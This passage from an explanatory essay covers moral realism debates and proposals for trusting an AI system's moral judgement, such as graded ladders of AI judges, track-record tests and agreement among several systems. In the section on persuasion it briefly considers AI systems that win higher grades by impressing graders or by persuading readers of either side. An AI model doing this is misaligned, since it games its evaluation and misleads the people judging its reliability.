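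### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell University, denied that the two cases differ in this way, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) explains. People often use moral facts to explain events, as when they say that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. *Moral Explanations* gives a similar example, the claim that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise.

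Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe Sturgeon's test for whether an assumption is relevant to an explanation. If the assumption is completely irrelevant, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon supposed for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and applied the test to Hitler's depravity. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have given the order, so his depravity seems relevant.

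The wrongness of burning the cat passes the test too. Most philosophers think that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So for the children's act not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different. They might be burning a toy, for instance, and then the observer would not have thought they were doing wrong.

Harman answered that passing this test is not enough. Peped's *Summary*, a set of teaching notes on Sturgeon, discusses the worry that moral facts might be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they depend on other facts but have no effects. A plane's shadow is roughly like this. If the shadow had not crossed a field, the plane would not have flown over that field, but the shadow doesn't move the plane. Similarly, the cat's suffering might both make the act wrong and cause the observer to condemn it, while the wrongness has no effect.

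Philosophers still disagree about whether Harman or Sturgeon was right. Field (2010) sides with Harman, but examines another defence of Sturgeon's view, called *program explanation*. When a vase breaks because it is fragile, particular molecular bonds give way, but its fragility guaranteed that some bonds would. Hitler's depravity might explain his crimes in the same way, by guaranteeing that he had some motives that would lead to them. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, also discusses the limits of Sturgeon's test but argues that moral properties are indispensable to some explanations.

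Even if moral facts explain events, those events may not settle a moral dispute. Suppose protests against pig farming grow. Someone who thinks the practice is wrong can say that people are protesting because it is wrong, while someone who thinks it is acceptable can say that they are protesting because they believe it is wrong. Both expect the same protests, so the growth of the protests doesn't show who is right. Events could show that only if the two moral views predicted different ones.

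### Watches, patients and interests

Harman left open the possibility that there are moral facts. Researchers can have evidence about the average American, even though the average American never causes anything, because facts about averages consist of facts about individuals. Moral facts might similarly consist of observable facts.

Many ordinary value judgements seem to be checkable by observation. A good watch keeps accurate time, which anyone can check against the radio. A heavy, waterproof watch is better for deep-sea diving, and a light, elegant one is better for a party. Once people say what they want a watch for, they can usually find out which one is better.

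This is much harder when people's interests conflict. Operating on the man in Room 306 would serve the interests of the other five patients but go against his own. The moral question is what the doctor should do given everyone's interests, and Harman did not find it obvious how facts about those interests could answer it.

### Railton on neglected interests

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, explained how observable consequences could be evidence for moral claims. He began with what is good for one person, using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton therefore says Lonnie has an *objective interest* in clear fluids. Facts about Lonnie's body and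 situation give him this interest, whether or not anyone knows about it.

Objective interests also affect what people want. Lonnie, ill on a trip, happens to drink some lime soda and feels better the next day. After several trips like this, he comes to prefer clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever learning why. Railton thinks that realism about value requires facts that are independent of what people think and able to influence it.

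Railton then argues that an "ought" can help to explain an event. For example, after a roof collapses under snow, a builder says that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight instead of two by six. This is a useful explanation, and it is short for the factual claim that a roof of that design needs thicker rafters to hold that much snow.

Railton treats moral rightness similarly. Roughly, an arrangement is right if a fully informed society would approve of it while giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. A society that largely ignores one group's interests is like a house with thin rafters. Railton expects the group to become dissatisfied, which could lead to unrest. Over time, this pressure may lead the society to change its rules to take more people's interests into account.

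An AI system could make forecasts based on this theory. Researchers could give it records of each group's income, health and legal rights in many countries, while hiding what happened next, much as CASP's organisers hide protein structures. The system would predict where strikes, riots or mass emigration followed. The researchers could then compare its forecasts with those of a similar system that had no information about which groups were neglected. If this information didn't improve the forecasts, that would be evidence against Railton's theory of unrest.

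A failed forecast of unrest would not disprove a moral claim, because neglecting people's interests creates only a potential for unrest. A government may suppress protest, and people who have never had certain rights may not know what they are missing. Unrest can also come from people who are losing an unfair advantage, as when eleven southern states left the United States in 1860 and 1861, largely to protect slavery. Pigs can't organise, so neglecting their interests leads to unrest only if people object on their behalf.

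Even perfect forecasts would show that neglecting a group is wrong only with Railton's premise that being wrong consists in failing to give everyone's interests equal weight in the way he describes. Someone who thinks the man in Room 306 has a right not to be cut up, whatever the balance of interests, could accept all the forecasts and reject the premise. The premise also doesn't settle whether pigs' interests count, since Railton says he is describing human value.

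Railton also accepts that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right. He discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave can agree that his behaviour is unjust and ask why that should matter to him. Verifying a moral claim would therefore not necessarily persuade anyone to act on it.

### Boyd on goods that support each other

Richard Boyd, another Cornell philosopher, defended a different naturalist account in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). People have many needs, including health, friendship, cooperation, and some control over their own lives. Boyd thought the things that meet these needs tend to support each other. Health makes it easier for people to cooperate, for instance, and cooperation helps keep them healthy. Mutual respect, education and democracy help maintain the balance. According to Boyd, moral goodness is this cluster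 of goods and whatever keeps them in balance.

He compared this to a biological species. No single feature makes an animal a tiger, but tigers share many features that occur together because of common ancestry and interbreeding. Biologists discover these features by studying tigers, not by analysing the word "tiger". A student essay published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) quotes Boyd as saying that observation plays the same role in ethics as in other empirical research about people.

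An AI system could predict which human goods will rise or fall together. It might forecast that two extra years of schooling would improve people's health, friendships and control over their lives as well as their incomes. Researchers could test this by offering the schooling to a random half of the applicants and following both halves for a decade. If human goods regularly undermined each other, that would be strong evidence against Boyd's theory.

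Concluding that the schooling is morally good requires the further premise that "good" refers to this cluster. Boyd defended this premise with a theory of how words get their meaning. Roughly, a term refers to whatever property guides people's use of it, so that their beliefs about that property tend to become more accurate over time. People used the word "water" to talk about H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what they drank and swam in.

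The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's theory by imagining a planet much like Earth where a different property guides people's use of "good", perhaps one that has more to do with keeping promises than with meeting needs. If a visitor from Earth argued with these people about breaking a promise, Boyd's theory implies that the visitor would be using the word in a different sense. But the two sides would seem to really disagree about what to do.

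Boyd's premise also doesn't settle every case in which goods conflict. A public health law may improve health while reducing people's control over their lives. These goods usually go together, but that doesn't determine how to weigh them when they conflict. Boyd allowed that some moral questions may have no definite answer, just as there may be none to whether two similar populations belong to the same species.

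### Finding out what goodness is

Railton and Boyd both need a premise that identifies a moral property with something people can study. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against such premises in 1903. Anyone who understands the words knows that a bachelor is unmarried, but someone can understand "pleasurable" and "good" and still wonder whether everything pleasurable is good. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same thing as pleasure or any other natural property.

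Harman pointed out that an argument like Moore's would "prove" that water isn't H₂O, since people who know no chemistry can wonder whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Moore's argument works, at best, against naturalists who claim that a moral word and a scientific description have the same meaning. Other naturalists can say that the two refer to the same property, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

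This answers Moore's objection but doesn't show how anyone could make the discovery. Chemists could start with samples that everyone agreed were water, split them into hydrogen and oxygen, and measure the proportions. In ethics, researchers would need to start with acts that everyone agreed were wrong and look for what they had in common. Murder and torture might qualify, but "harms someone who has interests" and "harms a human being" would probably fit those cases about equally well. The two descriptions differ over harming pigs, and people don't agree on whether that is wrong.

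Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, makes a related objection to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants AI systems to learn what people prefer and then satisfy those preferences. Sparks distinguishes "Does it satisfy a preference?" from "Is it good?" Majorities have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and Sparks thinks most people today prefer to treat animals horribly. Measuring these preferences accurately would not show that satisfying them is good.

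### Mill's experiment in living

People can also test a view of what is good by living according to it. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Mill's early life as such a test.

Mill, born in 1806, became one of the most influential British philosophers. His father, James Mill, was a close ally of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that only its amount matters, so a simple children's game is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. James Mill taught his son at home, starting him on Greek at three, and used praise and blame to make him associate his own pleasure with the general happiness. By 15, Mill had read Bentham and wanted to reform the world.

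In 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. He began to recover when a scene in a memoir moved him to tears, and he later found great comfort in Wordsworth's poems. He came to believe his training in analysis had worn away feelings that rested only on praise and blame. He concluded that people find happiness by aiming at something else.

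Anderson argues that Bentham's theory could not explain Mill's crisis or recovery, but Mill's later theory could. In the later theory, pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and people need to cultivate their feelings. She concludes that Mill's experience gave him good reason to change his view of what is good.

Mill's experience is evidence against the claim that a Benthamite education reliably leads to a happy life, but much weaker evidence against the claim that pleasure is the only good. A theory of what is good can be true even if people do better when they don't think about it. A follower of Bentham could also say that Mill's depression was bad because it was painful, that poetry helped because he enjoyed it, and that his father had chosen a poor way to produce pleasure.

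Mill is also a single case with no control for comparison, and overwork or a domineering father might explain his depression. An AI system could look for similar patterns in surveys that follow thousands of people for decades. But if a life is judged by whether the person finds it satisfying, people who have got used to having very little may appear to confirm a bad theory.

Mill tested a view of what makes a person's own life go well. A slave owner might live by his principles and be thoroughly satisfied, but his satisfaction would not be evidence that slavery is right.

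### Two policies and three people

To settle disputes about how to treat others, researchers would have to measure everyone's welfare and combine the results. Suppose an AI system forecasts the welfare of three people under two policies, on a scale from 0 to 10, and careful trials confirm the forecasts. Policy X gives them 9, 8 and 2, and policy Y gives each of them 6.

| Rule for combining the scores | Policy X | Policy Y | Better policy |
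|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 19 | 18 | X |
| Add their square roots | 7.24 | 7.35 | Y |
| Take the lowest | 2 | 6 | Y |

Adding the scores gives every extra unit of welfare the same weight, no matter who gets it. Adding the square roots of the scores gives more weight to units that go to people who have less. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then adds 1 to the total, the same as raising someone from 4 to 9. Taking the lowest score counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

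A square root is a number raised to the power 0.5, and a rule could use another power instead. Policy X comes out ahead if the power is between about 0.66 and 1, and policy Y if it is between 0 and about 0.66. The six welfare scores don't determine which power to use. In Go, a rule fixed in advance determines who has won, but here people disagree about which rule to use.

Better measurement would sometimes help. If it showed that the first person gets 7 from policy X instead of 9, policy X's total would fall to 17, and policy Y would be better under all three rules.

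It can also be unclear whether people who disagree about the rule have a moral disagreement or a factual one. Someone might add square roots because they suspect the scale exaggerates differences near the top, so that moving from 8 to 9 improves a life less than moving from 2 to 3. Psychologists could investigate whether it does. Someone else might trust the scale completely but add square roots because they think helping badly off people matters more. Both would do the same calculation, but evidence about the scale could change only the first person's mind.

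### What each moral theory would count as confirmation

Philosophers with different views of moral truth could accept the same measurements and disagree about what they confirm. Take the claim that farming pigs for food is wrong:

| View | What would make the claim true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Pig farming has the natural property that wrongness consists in | Evidence that it has this property, plus reasons to identify the property with wrongness |
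| Non-naturalist realism | A moral fact that is not part of the natural world | Intuition and careful reflection, informed by facts about pigs |
| Constructivism | Agents under specified ideal conditions would reject pig farming | Evidence about what such agents would accept |
| Relativism | The norms of a particular group condemn it | Surveys or other evidence about those norms |
| Error theory | Nothing, because no claim that something is wrong is true | Nothing |

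A non-naturalist still needs observation to find out whether pigs suffer, but doesn't expect it to show that causing suffering is wrong. Majors suggests that non-naturalists should be open to the idea that moral properties have effects. If these properties do have effects, we might learn more from observation, but someone would have to find an effect that rival moral views don't predict.

Relativism makes moral claims fairly easy to check once people have chosen the group whose norms count. In a society whose norms clearly permit pig farming, a survey would show that the claim "pig farming is wrong" is false relative to that society. Many reformers would reject this test because they think the norms themselves are mistaken.

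An error theorist thinks that people who call pig farming wrong are trying to state a fact, but that no such fact exists. Harman called a similar position extreme nihilism and noted that it is hard to accept because it implies that slavery was not unjust. If error theory is true, evidence can't confirm that any particular practice is wrong, but evidence might support error theory itself. If upbringing, culture and evolution fully explain our moral beliefs, we may have no reason to suppose that there are moral facts as well.

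Naturalists can reply to this with David Copp's argument, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that to be good is to promote social cooperation. If so, and if evolution inclined people to approve of whatever helps them cooperate, then it inclined them to approve of what is good. This reply depends on Copp's claim about what goodness is, which the evolutionary evidence doesn't establish.

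Constructivism may be easier to test than it first appears. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that we can verify what people would care about under certain hypothetical conditions. Researchers can't make anyone fully informed, but they could study the effects of smaller gains in information. Railton considers this possibility for his own account. In his example, Lonnie craves milk but would no longer want to act on the craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A long series of such steps might indicate what a fully informed Lonnie would want.

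An AI system could predict the result of each step, such as how people's views on pig farming would change after they visited a farm and after they read about the farmers' livelihoods. Researchers could give half the participants these experiences in one order and half in the other, then compare their final views with the predictions. If the order made a lasting difference, there might be no single answer to what fully informed people would accept. Railton warns of another problem, that giving people so much information may change the psychology the researchers want to study.

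Accurate forecasts would show only what people would accept as they became better informed. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we presumably can't verify the claim that moral facts are just facts about idealised attitudes. A non-naturalist could accept every result of the experiment and still think that fully informed people might be wrong about pigs.

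## Proposals for trusting an AI's moral judgement without a direct check

Forecasts and experiments might show what people would come to believe about pig farming, but not whether they would be right. People accept many other claims they can't check because they trust whoever makes them, as patients trust doctors and most drivers trust mechanics. If an AI system judged moral questions better than any person, people might reasonably accept its verdict on pig farming too, but they would need some reason to believe it was the better judge.

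### Choosing an expert without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of the two, including any qualifications they have awarded
- signs that an expert is biased or has something to gain
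- each expert's past record

Novices often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign that the first has greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing more than the other expert.

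Bias is often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Alvin Goldman thinks past records may be a novice's best evidence of which experts to trust. Novices can check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that novices don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands. It is a bigger worry with yes-or-no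 questions, although a person who guesses has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right.

### The credentials problem

The claim that pig farming is wrong can't be checked against a later event, as the prediction of an eclipse can. The philosopher Michael Cholbi describes a *credentials problem* for moral experts. Experts don't need moral advice, and people who do need it know too little to tell whether advice about a complicated case is correct.

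In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi argues that moral experts must know moral theory, both to be experts at all and to advise others. This suggests that an AI system's knowledge of moral theory could be tested as a qualification, and it could probably pass an exam on what Kant and Bentham thought. But if expertise requires knowing the *correct* theory, the examiners would first have to know which theory is correct.

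Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, makes a similar point about track records. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) quotes her as saying that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" to show who is getting things right. Weather forecasters have such a check, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that it rained. McGrath adds that philosophers have examined moral questions thoroughly without converging on answers.

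People who can't identify moral experts might decide to treat everyone's moral judgement as equally good. Sherman shows that this would commit them to whatever a large majority believes, so it isn't a cautious choice. He was inclined to think there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a 2014 Gallup poll found that most Americans disagreed, so he would have had to become confident that it is wrong. If the opinions of people in the past also count, people might even have to doubt that slavery is wrong.

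McGrath allows some exceptions. In reply to an objection by the philosopher Nathan King, she agreed that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgement. They could see this without a moral verifier, because financial interests also distort judgement about things that others can check. She also thinks people can give less weight to moral views that rest entirely on fallacious arguments.

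By the same reasoning, people should be suspicious of an AI judge that a meat company has trained to assess pig farming, and of one that gets basic facts about pigs wrong. These tests would rule out some bad judges, but a judge with no obvious bias, accurate facts and valid arguments could still start from false moral premises.

### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects AI systems to get closer to the right answers than people do. He thinks current language models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

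One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason and developers modify the systems to do better. The improved systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. At each stage, the judges try to reward philosophical skill rather than agreement with their own views, though they can still treat an absurd conclusion as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

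The ladder works only if people and AI systems can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog finds this plausible because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. A commenter on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, replied that this was "not at all obvious".

People can recognise some kinds of skill that they lack, but they can also miss a subtle mistake. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the error. Philosophical arguments may be even harder to assess. To know that an argument succeeds, a judge has to know that no objection defeats it. Whether an objection works depends on the possible replies, much as the value of a move in Go depends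 on the moves that could follow.

Recognising a skilled philosopher is also different from recognising a true conclusion. Many philosophers admire Parfit but think he was wrong about important questions. If judges reward only skill, the ladder could produce more and more impressive arguments without getting closer to the truth.

Small doubts about each step also add up. Suppose each generation has a 0.9 probability of correctly grading the next, whatever happened at the earlier steps. The probability that ten steps all work is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Raising it to 0.9 would require a probability of about 0.99 at each step.

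However, the steps may not be independent. If the main uncertainty is whether anyone can recognise philosophy better than their own, most of the steps will probably succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten work could be well above 0.35. But later steps might be harder, and people might not notice when a step went wrong, because its judges would still rate the next generation highly.

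Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ability to recognise good philosophy might not extend beyond some level. He also worries that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case greater skill would not lead everyone to the same view. MoReBench's rubrics already gave similar marks to good answers that reached opposite conclusions.

He replies that anyone competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that someone competent enough in philosophy might similarly see which moral theories are true. But biologists used their skill to interpret evidence that rival theories had to explain, such as fossils, breeding experiments and eventually DNA. The comparison supports the ladder only if moral philosophers have similar evidence.

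### Why persuasion is a poor test

Developers who modify a system to get higher grades may also make it better at impressing the graders, who could then give it higher marks even if its conclusions were no more likely to be true.

Persuasiveness can increase without any change in the merits of the claim. If an AI system raised three times as much money for a charity as a professional fundraiser does, using only true statements, the charity wouldn't be three times as deserving.

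Being convinced by an argument is evidence for its conclusion only if people are more likely to be convinced when the conclusion is true. Suppose an AI system convinces 80% of readers when it argues for something true and 40% when it argues for something false. A reader who finds its argument convincing should double the odds that the conclusion is true, because 80/40 = 2. If the system becomes more persuasive, being convinced by it can become weaker evidence. For example, if it convinces 96% of readers when it argues for something true and 94% when it argues for something false, the odds should hardly change, because 96/94 is only about 1.02.

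Researchers could test whether a system can persuade people of either side of a moral question by asking it to argue to one group of readers that pig farming is wrong and to another that it is acceptable. If it usually convinced both groups, neither group's reaction would be much evidence about whether pig farming is wrong. Researchers could also have two systems debate the question and then swap sides. If the same system won both times, the audience would have learned only that it was the better debater.

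Trained philosophers may be harder to sway than people deciding whether to donate. But the ladder would work only if every generation of judges resisted such persuasion, including AI judges whose weaknesses people might not know.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman may be the most promising. It starts with several superintelligent AI systems (far more capable than any person), each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for forming beliefs. They might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or to a theory's simplicity versus its fit with every piece of data.

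Researchers would then compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the most successful systems moral and philosophical questions and trust their answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the answers of systems that use several of the best constitutions, so that the peculiarities of one constitution don't determine the result.

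Shulman's plan avoids asking people to assess philosophical arguments that they may not understand. It gives AI judges a track record like the ones Goldman recommends, but on questions outside ethics. Biologists can rely on AlphaFold's confidence scores for unmeasured proteins because researchers have tested those scores on other proteins. Under Shulman's plan, people would have to trust AI judges on ethics based on their record in physics and forecasting.

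Suppose constitution A gets 9,000 of 10,000 checkable questions right and constitution B gets 8,500 right. The difference is too large to be luck, so A is better at questions like these. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that whatever makes A better at these questions also makes it better at ethics, and a 40% chance that the record is irrelevant, in which case A and B are equally likely to be the better moral judge. The probability that A is the better moral judge is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Testing both on another million physics questions would hardly change this, because the remaining doubt is about whether success in physics carries over to ethics.

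Even a perfect link between skill at checkable questions and skill at moral reasoning might not be enough to justify trusting an AI's moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that someone may need the right moral intuitions to begin with, and that careful reasoning might only make mistaken beliefs more consistent. Two systems could make identical predictions about the weather, protein structures and elections, and so score the same on checkable questions, yet give completely different weight to the suffering of pigs.

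He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack some common human biases. For example, people tend to neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A system without this bias might give more weight to the number of pigs on farms, but it would still have to judge how much each pig matters. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman* (2016) records an earlier discussion of how people can examine their intuitions about which beings deserve moral concern. Different ways of examining these intuitions might give different answers about pigs without affecting how well a system predicts anything else.

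Bentham's Bulldog argues that if this plan doesn't work, it is hard to see what could assure people that an AI system had the right answers. A commenter at Forethought objected that people don't have to rely on track records alone. They can also consider how ethics differs from subjects whose answers can be checked, and whether the principles a system follows seem plausible in their own right.

Another comment suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The first reader thought this was an improvement, but one that left open how to decide which answers count as right.

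Researchers could test moral judgement by training AI systems with different constitutions only on texts from before 1700, then seeing which ones conclude that slavery is wrong. A system that did so would have reached a view most people now hold without copying it from modern writers. But some people condemned slavery before 1700, so the researchers would have to make sure the system wasn't repeating them. The test also assumes that the modern view is right, which is a safe assumption about slavery but not about questions that still divide people.

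In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that produces a podcast, Shulman said that society may need to do a lot to improve its ability to trust, verify and test AI systems' claims to give honest advice.

People would also have to decide, before hearing the winner's answers, how far they would follow it. One commenter predicted that a superintelligent AI would say moral realism is false and that philosophers would refuse to believe it. If people accept a judge's verdict only when they like it, they are giving little weight to its record on other questions.

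### When several systems agree

The proposals might support each other. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AI systems in different ways and trusting them on questions where they agree. If they were all finding the truth, they should tend to reach the same answers.

Goldman explains when agreement between experts is additional evidence. Suppose a novice already knows that expert X believes a claim and then learns that expert Y believes it too. The odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

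P(Y agrees with X, given that X is right) / P(Y agrees with X, given that X is wrong).

If Y blindly follows X, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% of the time in both cases. Y's opinion helps only if Y would sometimes catch X's mistakes. Y might have run a separate experiment, for example, or carefully considered objections that X overlooked.

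Suppose five AI judges answer a yes-or-no moral question, each is right 70% of the time, and before hearing from them we think that either answer is equally likely. One judge's verdict gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If all five agree, the odds depend on how their mistakes are related:

| How the judges are related | Odds that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| All five are copies of one judge | 2.3 to 1 |
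| The same influence misleads all five on one question in ten | 2.5 to 1 |
| Each of the other four copies the first judge half the time | 6.8 to 1 |
| All five are independent | 69 to 1 |

Each agreeing verdict from an independent judge with 70% accuracy multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so five verdicts give odds of about 69 to 1. The shared influence in the second row lowers this to about 2.5 to 1. To be 70% accurate overall, each judge must be right about 78% of the time on the nine questions out of ten where the influence is absent. All five then give the right answer to about 25.6% of all questions and the wrong answer to about 10%. Nearly all of these shared errors come from the influence.

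David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle that agreement has no extra value when experts aren't independent. He thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. People often choose whom to follow, and if they are good at choosing reliable leaders, the size of a leader's following may be evidence that the leader is reliable. Copies of an AI model don't choose which model to copy, so five copies that agree give no more support than one.

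Even systems from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. If most of that text treats farming pigs as normal, several systems could conclude, for the same bad reason, that it is acceptable. Giving them different epistemic constitutions might not remove this influence.

Researchers can measure how often systems make the same mistakes by testing them on questions with known answers. If five systems are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five should be wrong on only about 0.24% (0.3⁵) of yes-or-no questions, and the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 69 to 1. If all five were wrong on 10% of the questions, those odds would be much lower. But systems that make different mistakes in arithmetic might still share a moral prejudice, which an arithmetic test wouldn't detect.

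Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two systems give opposite answers to a precise moral question that has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. People then have reason to doubt both until they can explain the difference, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

### Knowledge without verification

Perhaps people ask too much when they demand a verifier. Bentham's Bulldog gives several examples of things he thinks he knows even though nobody can directly verify them. One is that stars that have moved beyond the visible universe still exist. Another is that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with misleading signs of age. A third is that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished.

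He thinks philosophers have this kind of knowledge too, for example that logical positivism is false. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. This principle seems to be neither, so it appears to fail its own test. Someone who rejected every moral claim only because no observation could verify it would have a similar problem.

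Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not skill at philosophy, but it gave people a general ability to reason. Bentham's Bulldog infers that AI systems could do better if developers deliberately trained them to think clearly about philosophy. He considers the objection that a system unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad, and replies that current systems, having learned from human writing, already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. If consciousness turned out to be necessary, he thinks people should build conscious systems to do moral philosophy.

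A commenter at Forethought objected to the example of distant stars. Physicists have a well-tested theory of why some stars are out of sight, and it gives no reason to think those stars cease to exist when they pass the edge of the visible universe. The commenter argued that people learn about unverifiable matters by gathering evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, and that ethics works the same way.

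Observation alone can't show that the universe is more than five minutes old. If it had appeared five minutes ago with exactly the right memories, fossils and starlight, everything would look the same. People who reject this idea must be relying on something else, such as a preference for simpler explanations. It is much less clear which moral view such a preference would favour, since giving equal weight to all suffering and caring only about human beings are both simple principles.

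McGrath's later work offers another way for observation to support moral claims. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of her 2019 book of the same name, describes someone who believes that a certain practice is seriously wrong and that a friend is a morally decent person. Learning that the friend does it regularly gives that person some reason to think the practice may not be so bad.

For example, suppose I am 80% sure that the practice is seriously wrong, which is odds of 4 to 1. I think there is a 10% chance that my friend would do it if it were seriously wrong, and a 50% chance if it weren't. When I learn that my friend does it, I multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5, which gives 0.8 to 1. My confidence falls to about 44%.

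An AI system's moral verdict could be evidence in the same way. But the calculation starts from my belief that my friend is decent, and someone else might reasonably conclude that my friend is less decent than I thought. Phillips similarly says that the evidence bears on the moral claim only given an assumption about the friend. With an AI judge, we would have to assume that it is reliable about ethics, which is what people were trying to find out.

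Some moral claims hardly need this kind of support. Phillips suggests that the best candidates for self-evident moral truths are modest ones, such as the claim that we have a reason not to do something if it would cause pain. People can probably know this without a verifier. But someone who defends pig farming could accept it and still argue that other reasons matter more. A verifier would be most useful when people have to decide how to weigh these reasons, or when an AI system rejects something nearly everyone believes.

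### Accepting a moral claim on testimony

Some philosophers would be uneasy about simply taking an AI system's word on ethics, even if people had good reason to think it was reliable. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* contrasts a case of trust that seems normal with one that seems suspicious. In the first, Luc asks Sarah, who knows a lot about geography, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. In the second, John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so.

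McGrath presents this as a puzzle for moral realism. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on them should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. The puzzle also affects constructivists who, like realists, think moral questions have the same correct answers for everyone.

The proposed solution is that deferring to Stephanie seems odd because John has no reason to think she is a better judge than he is, and deferring to an equal seems odd on any subject. On this view, it would not be strange for John to defer to someone he knew to be a better moral judge, whether a person or an AI system. But to know this, he would have to solve the credentials problem.

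The puzzle would not arise for much of an AI system's advice, because that advice would not be purely moral. John might already believe that he should give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar and ask only which charity that is. A teacher who is angry with a disruptive student might ask a colleague to suggest a fair grade for the student's paper. Similarly, someone who already thinks that farming animals is wrong if they suffer greatly could ask an AI system how much pigs suffer, and rely on its answer as they would on a vet's.

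The philosopher Alison Hills has a different objection to relying on moral testimony. Suppose Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend, who says that it is wrong, and she believes the friend without thinking further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may come to *know* that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't *understand* why. Eleanor couldn't explain the reasons in her own words or work out whether they also apply to eggs or leather. Hills thinks that acting well involves doing the right thing for the right reasons, which Eleanor can't do unless she understands them.

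David Enoch, who defends moral deference, replies that other people have a stake in whether we get things right. If I would make the right choice in 70 of 100 moral decisions by myself, and in 90 by following a more reliable judge, then insisting on my own judgement means making 20 more wrong choices. The people I wrong would have good reason to complain that I had put my own moral understanding ahead of their interests.

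Enoch's reply is convincing if I know the judge is more reliable than I am. Hills could still say that something of value is missing when I merely follow instructions, as it is when a proof checker accepts a proof that nobody understands. But the proof checker can confirm the theorem, while in ethics the figure of 90 for the judge's reliability would itself need support.

Instead of simply deferring to an AI system's moral judgement, people could often ask for its reasons. The system might point out that someone condemns cruelty to dogs but not similar treatment of pigs, and ask what difference justifies this. The person could then think it through and reach a conclusion they understood. This wouldn't work if the reasons were too complicated for anyone to follow, and people could still be persuaded by wrong arguments.

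People can also act on a verdict without believing it. Someone might give up pork while thinking the question over, and would lose fairly little if the AI system turned out to be wrong. If a government banned pig farming on the same advice, farmers would lose much more, and they might have no reason to trust the system.
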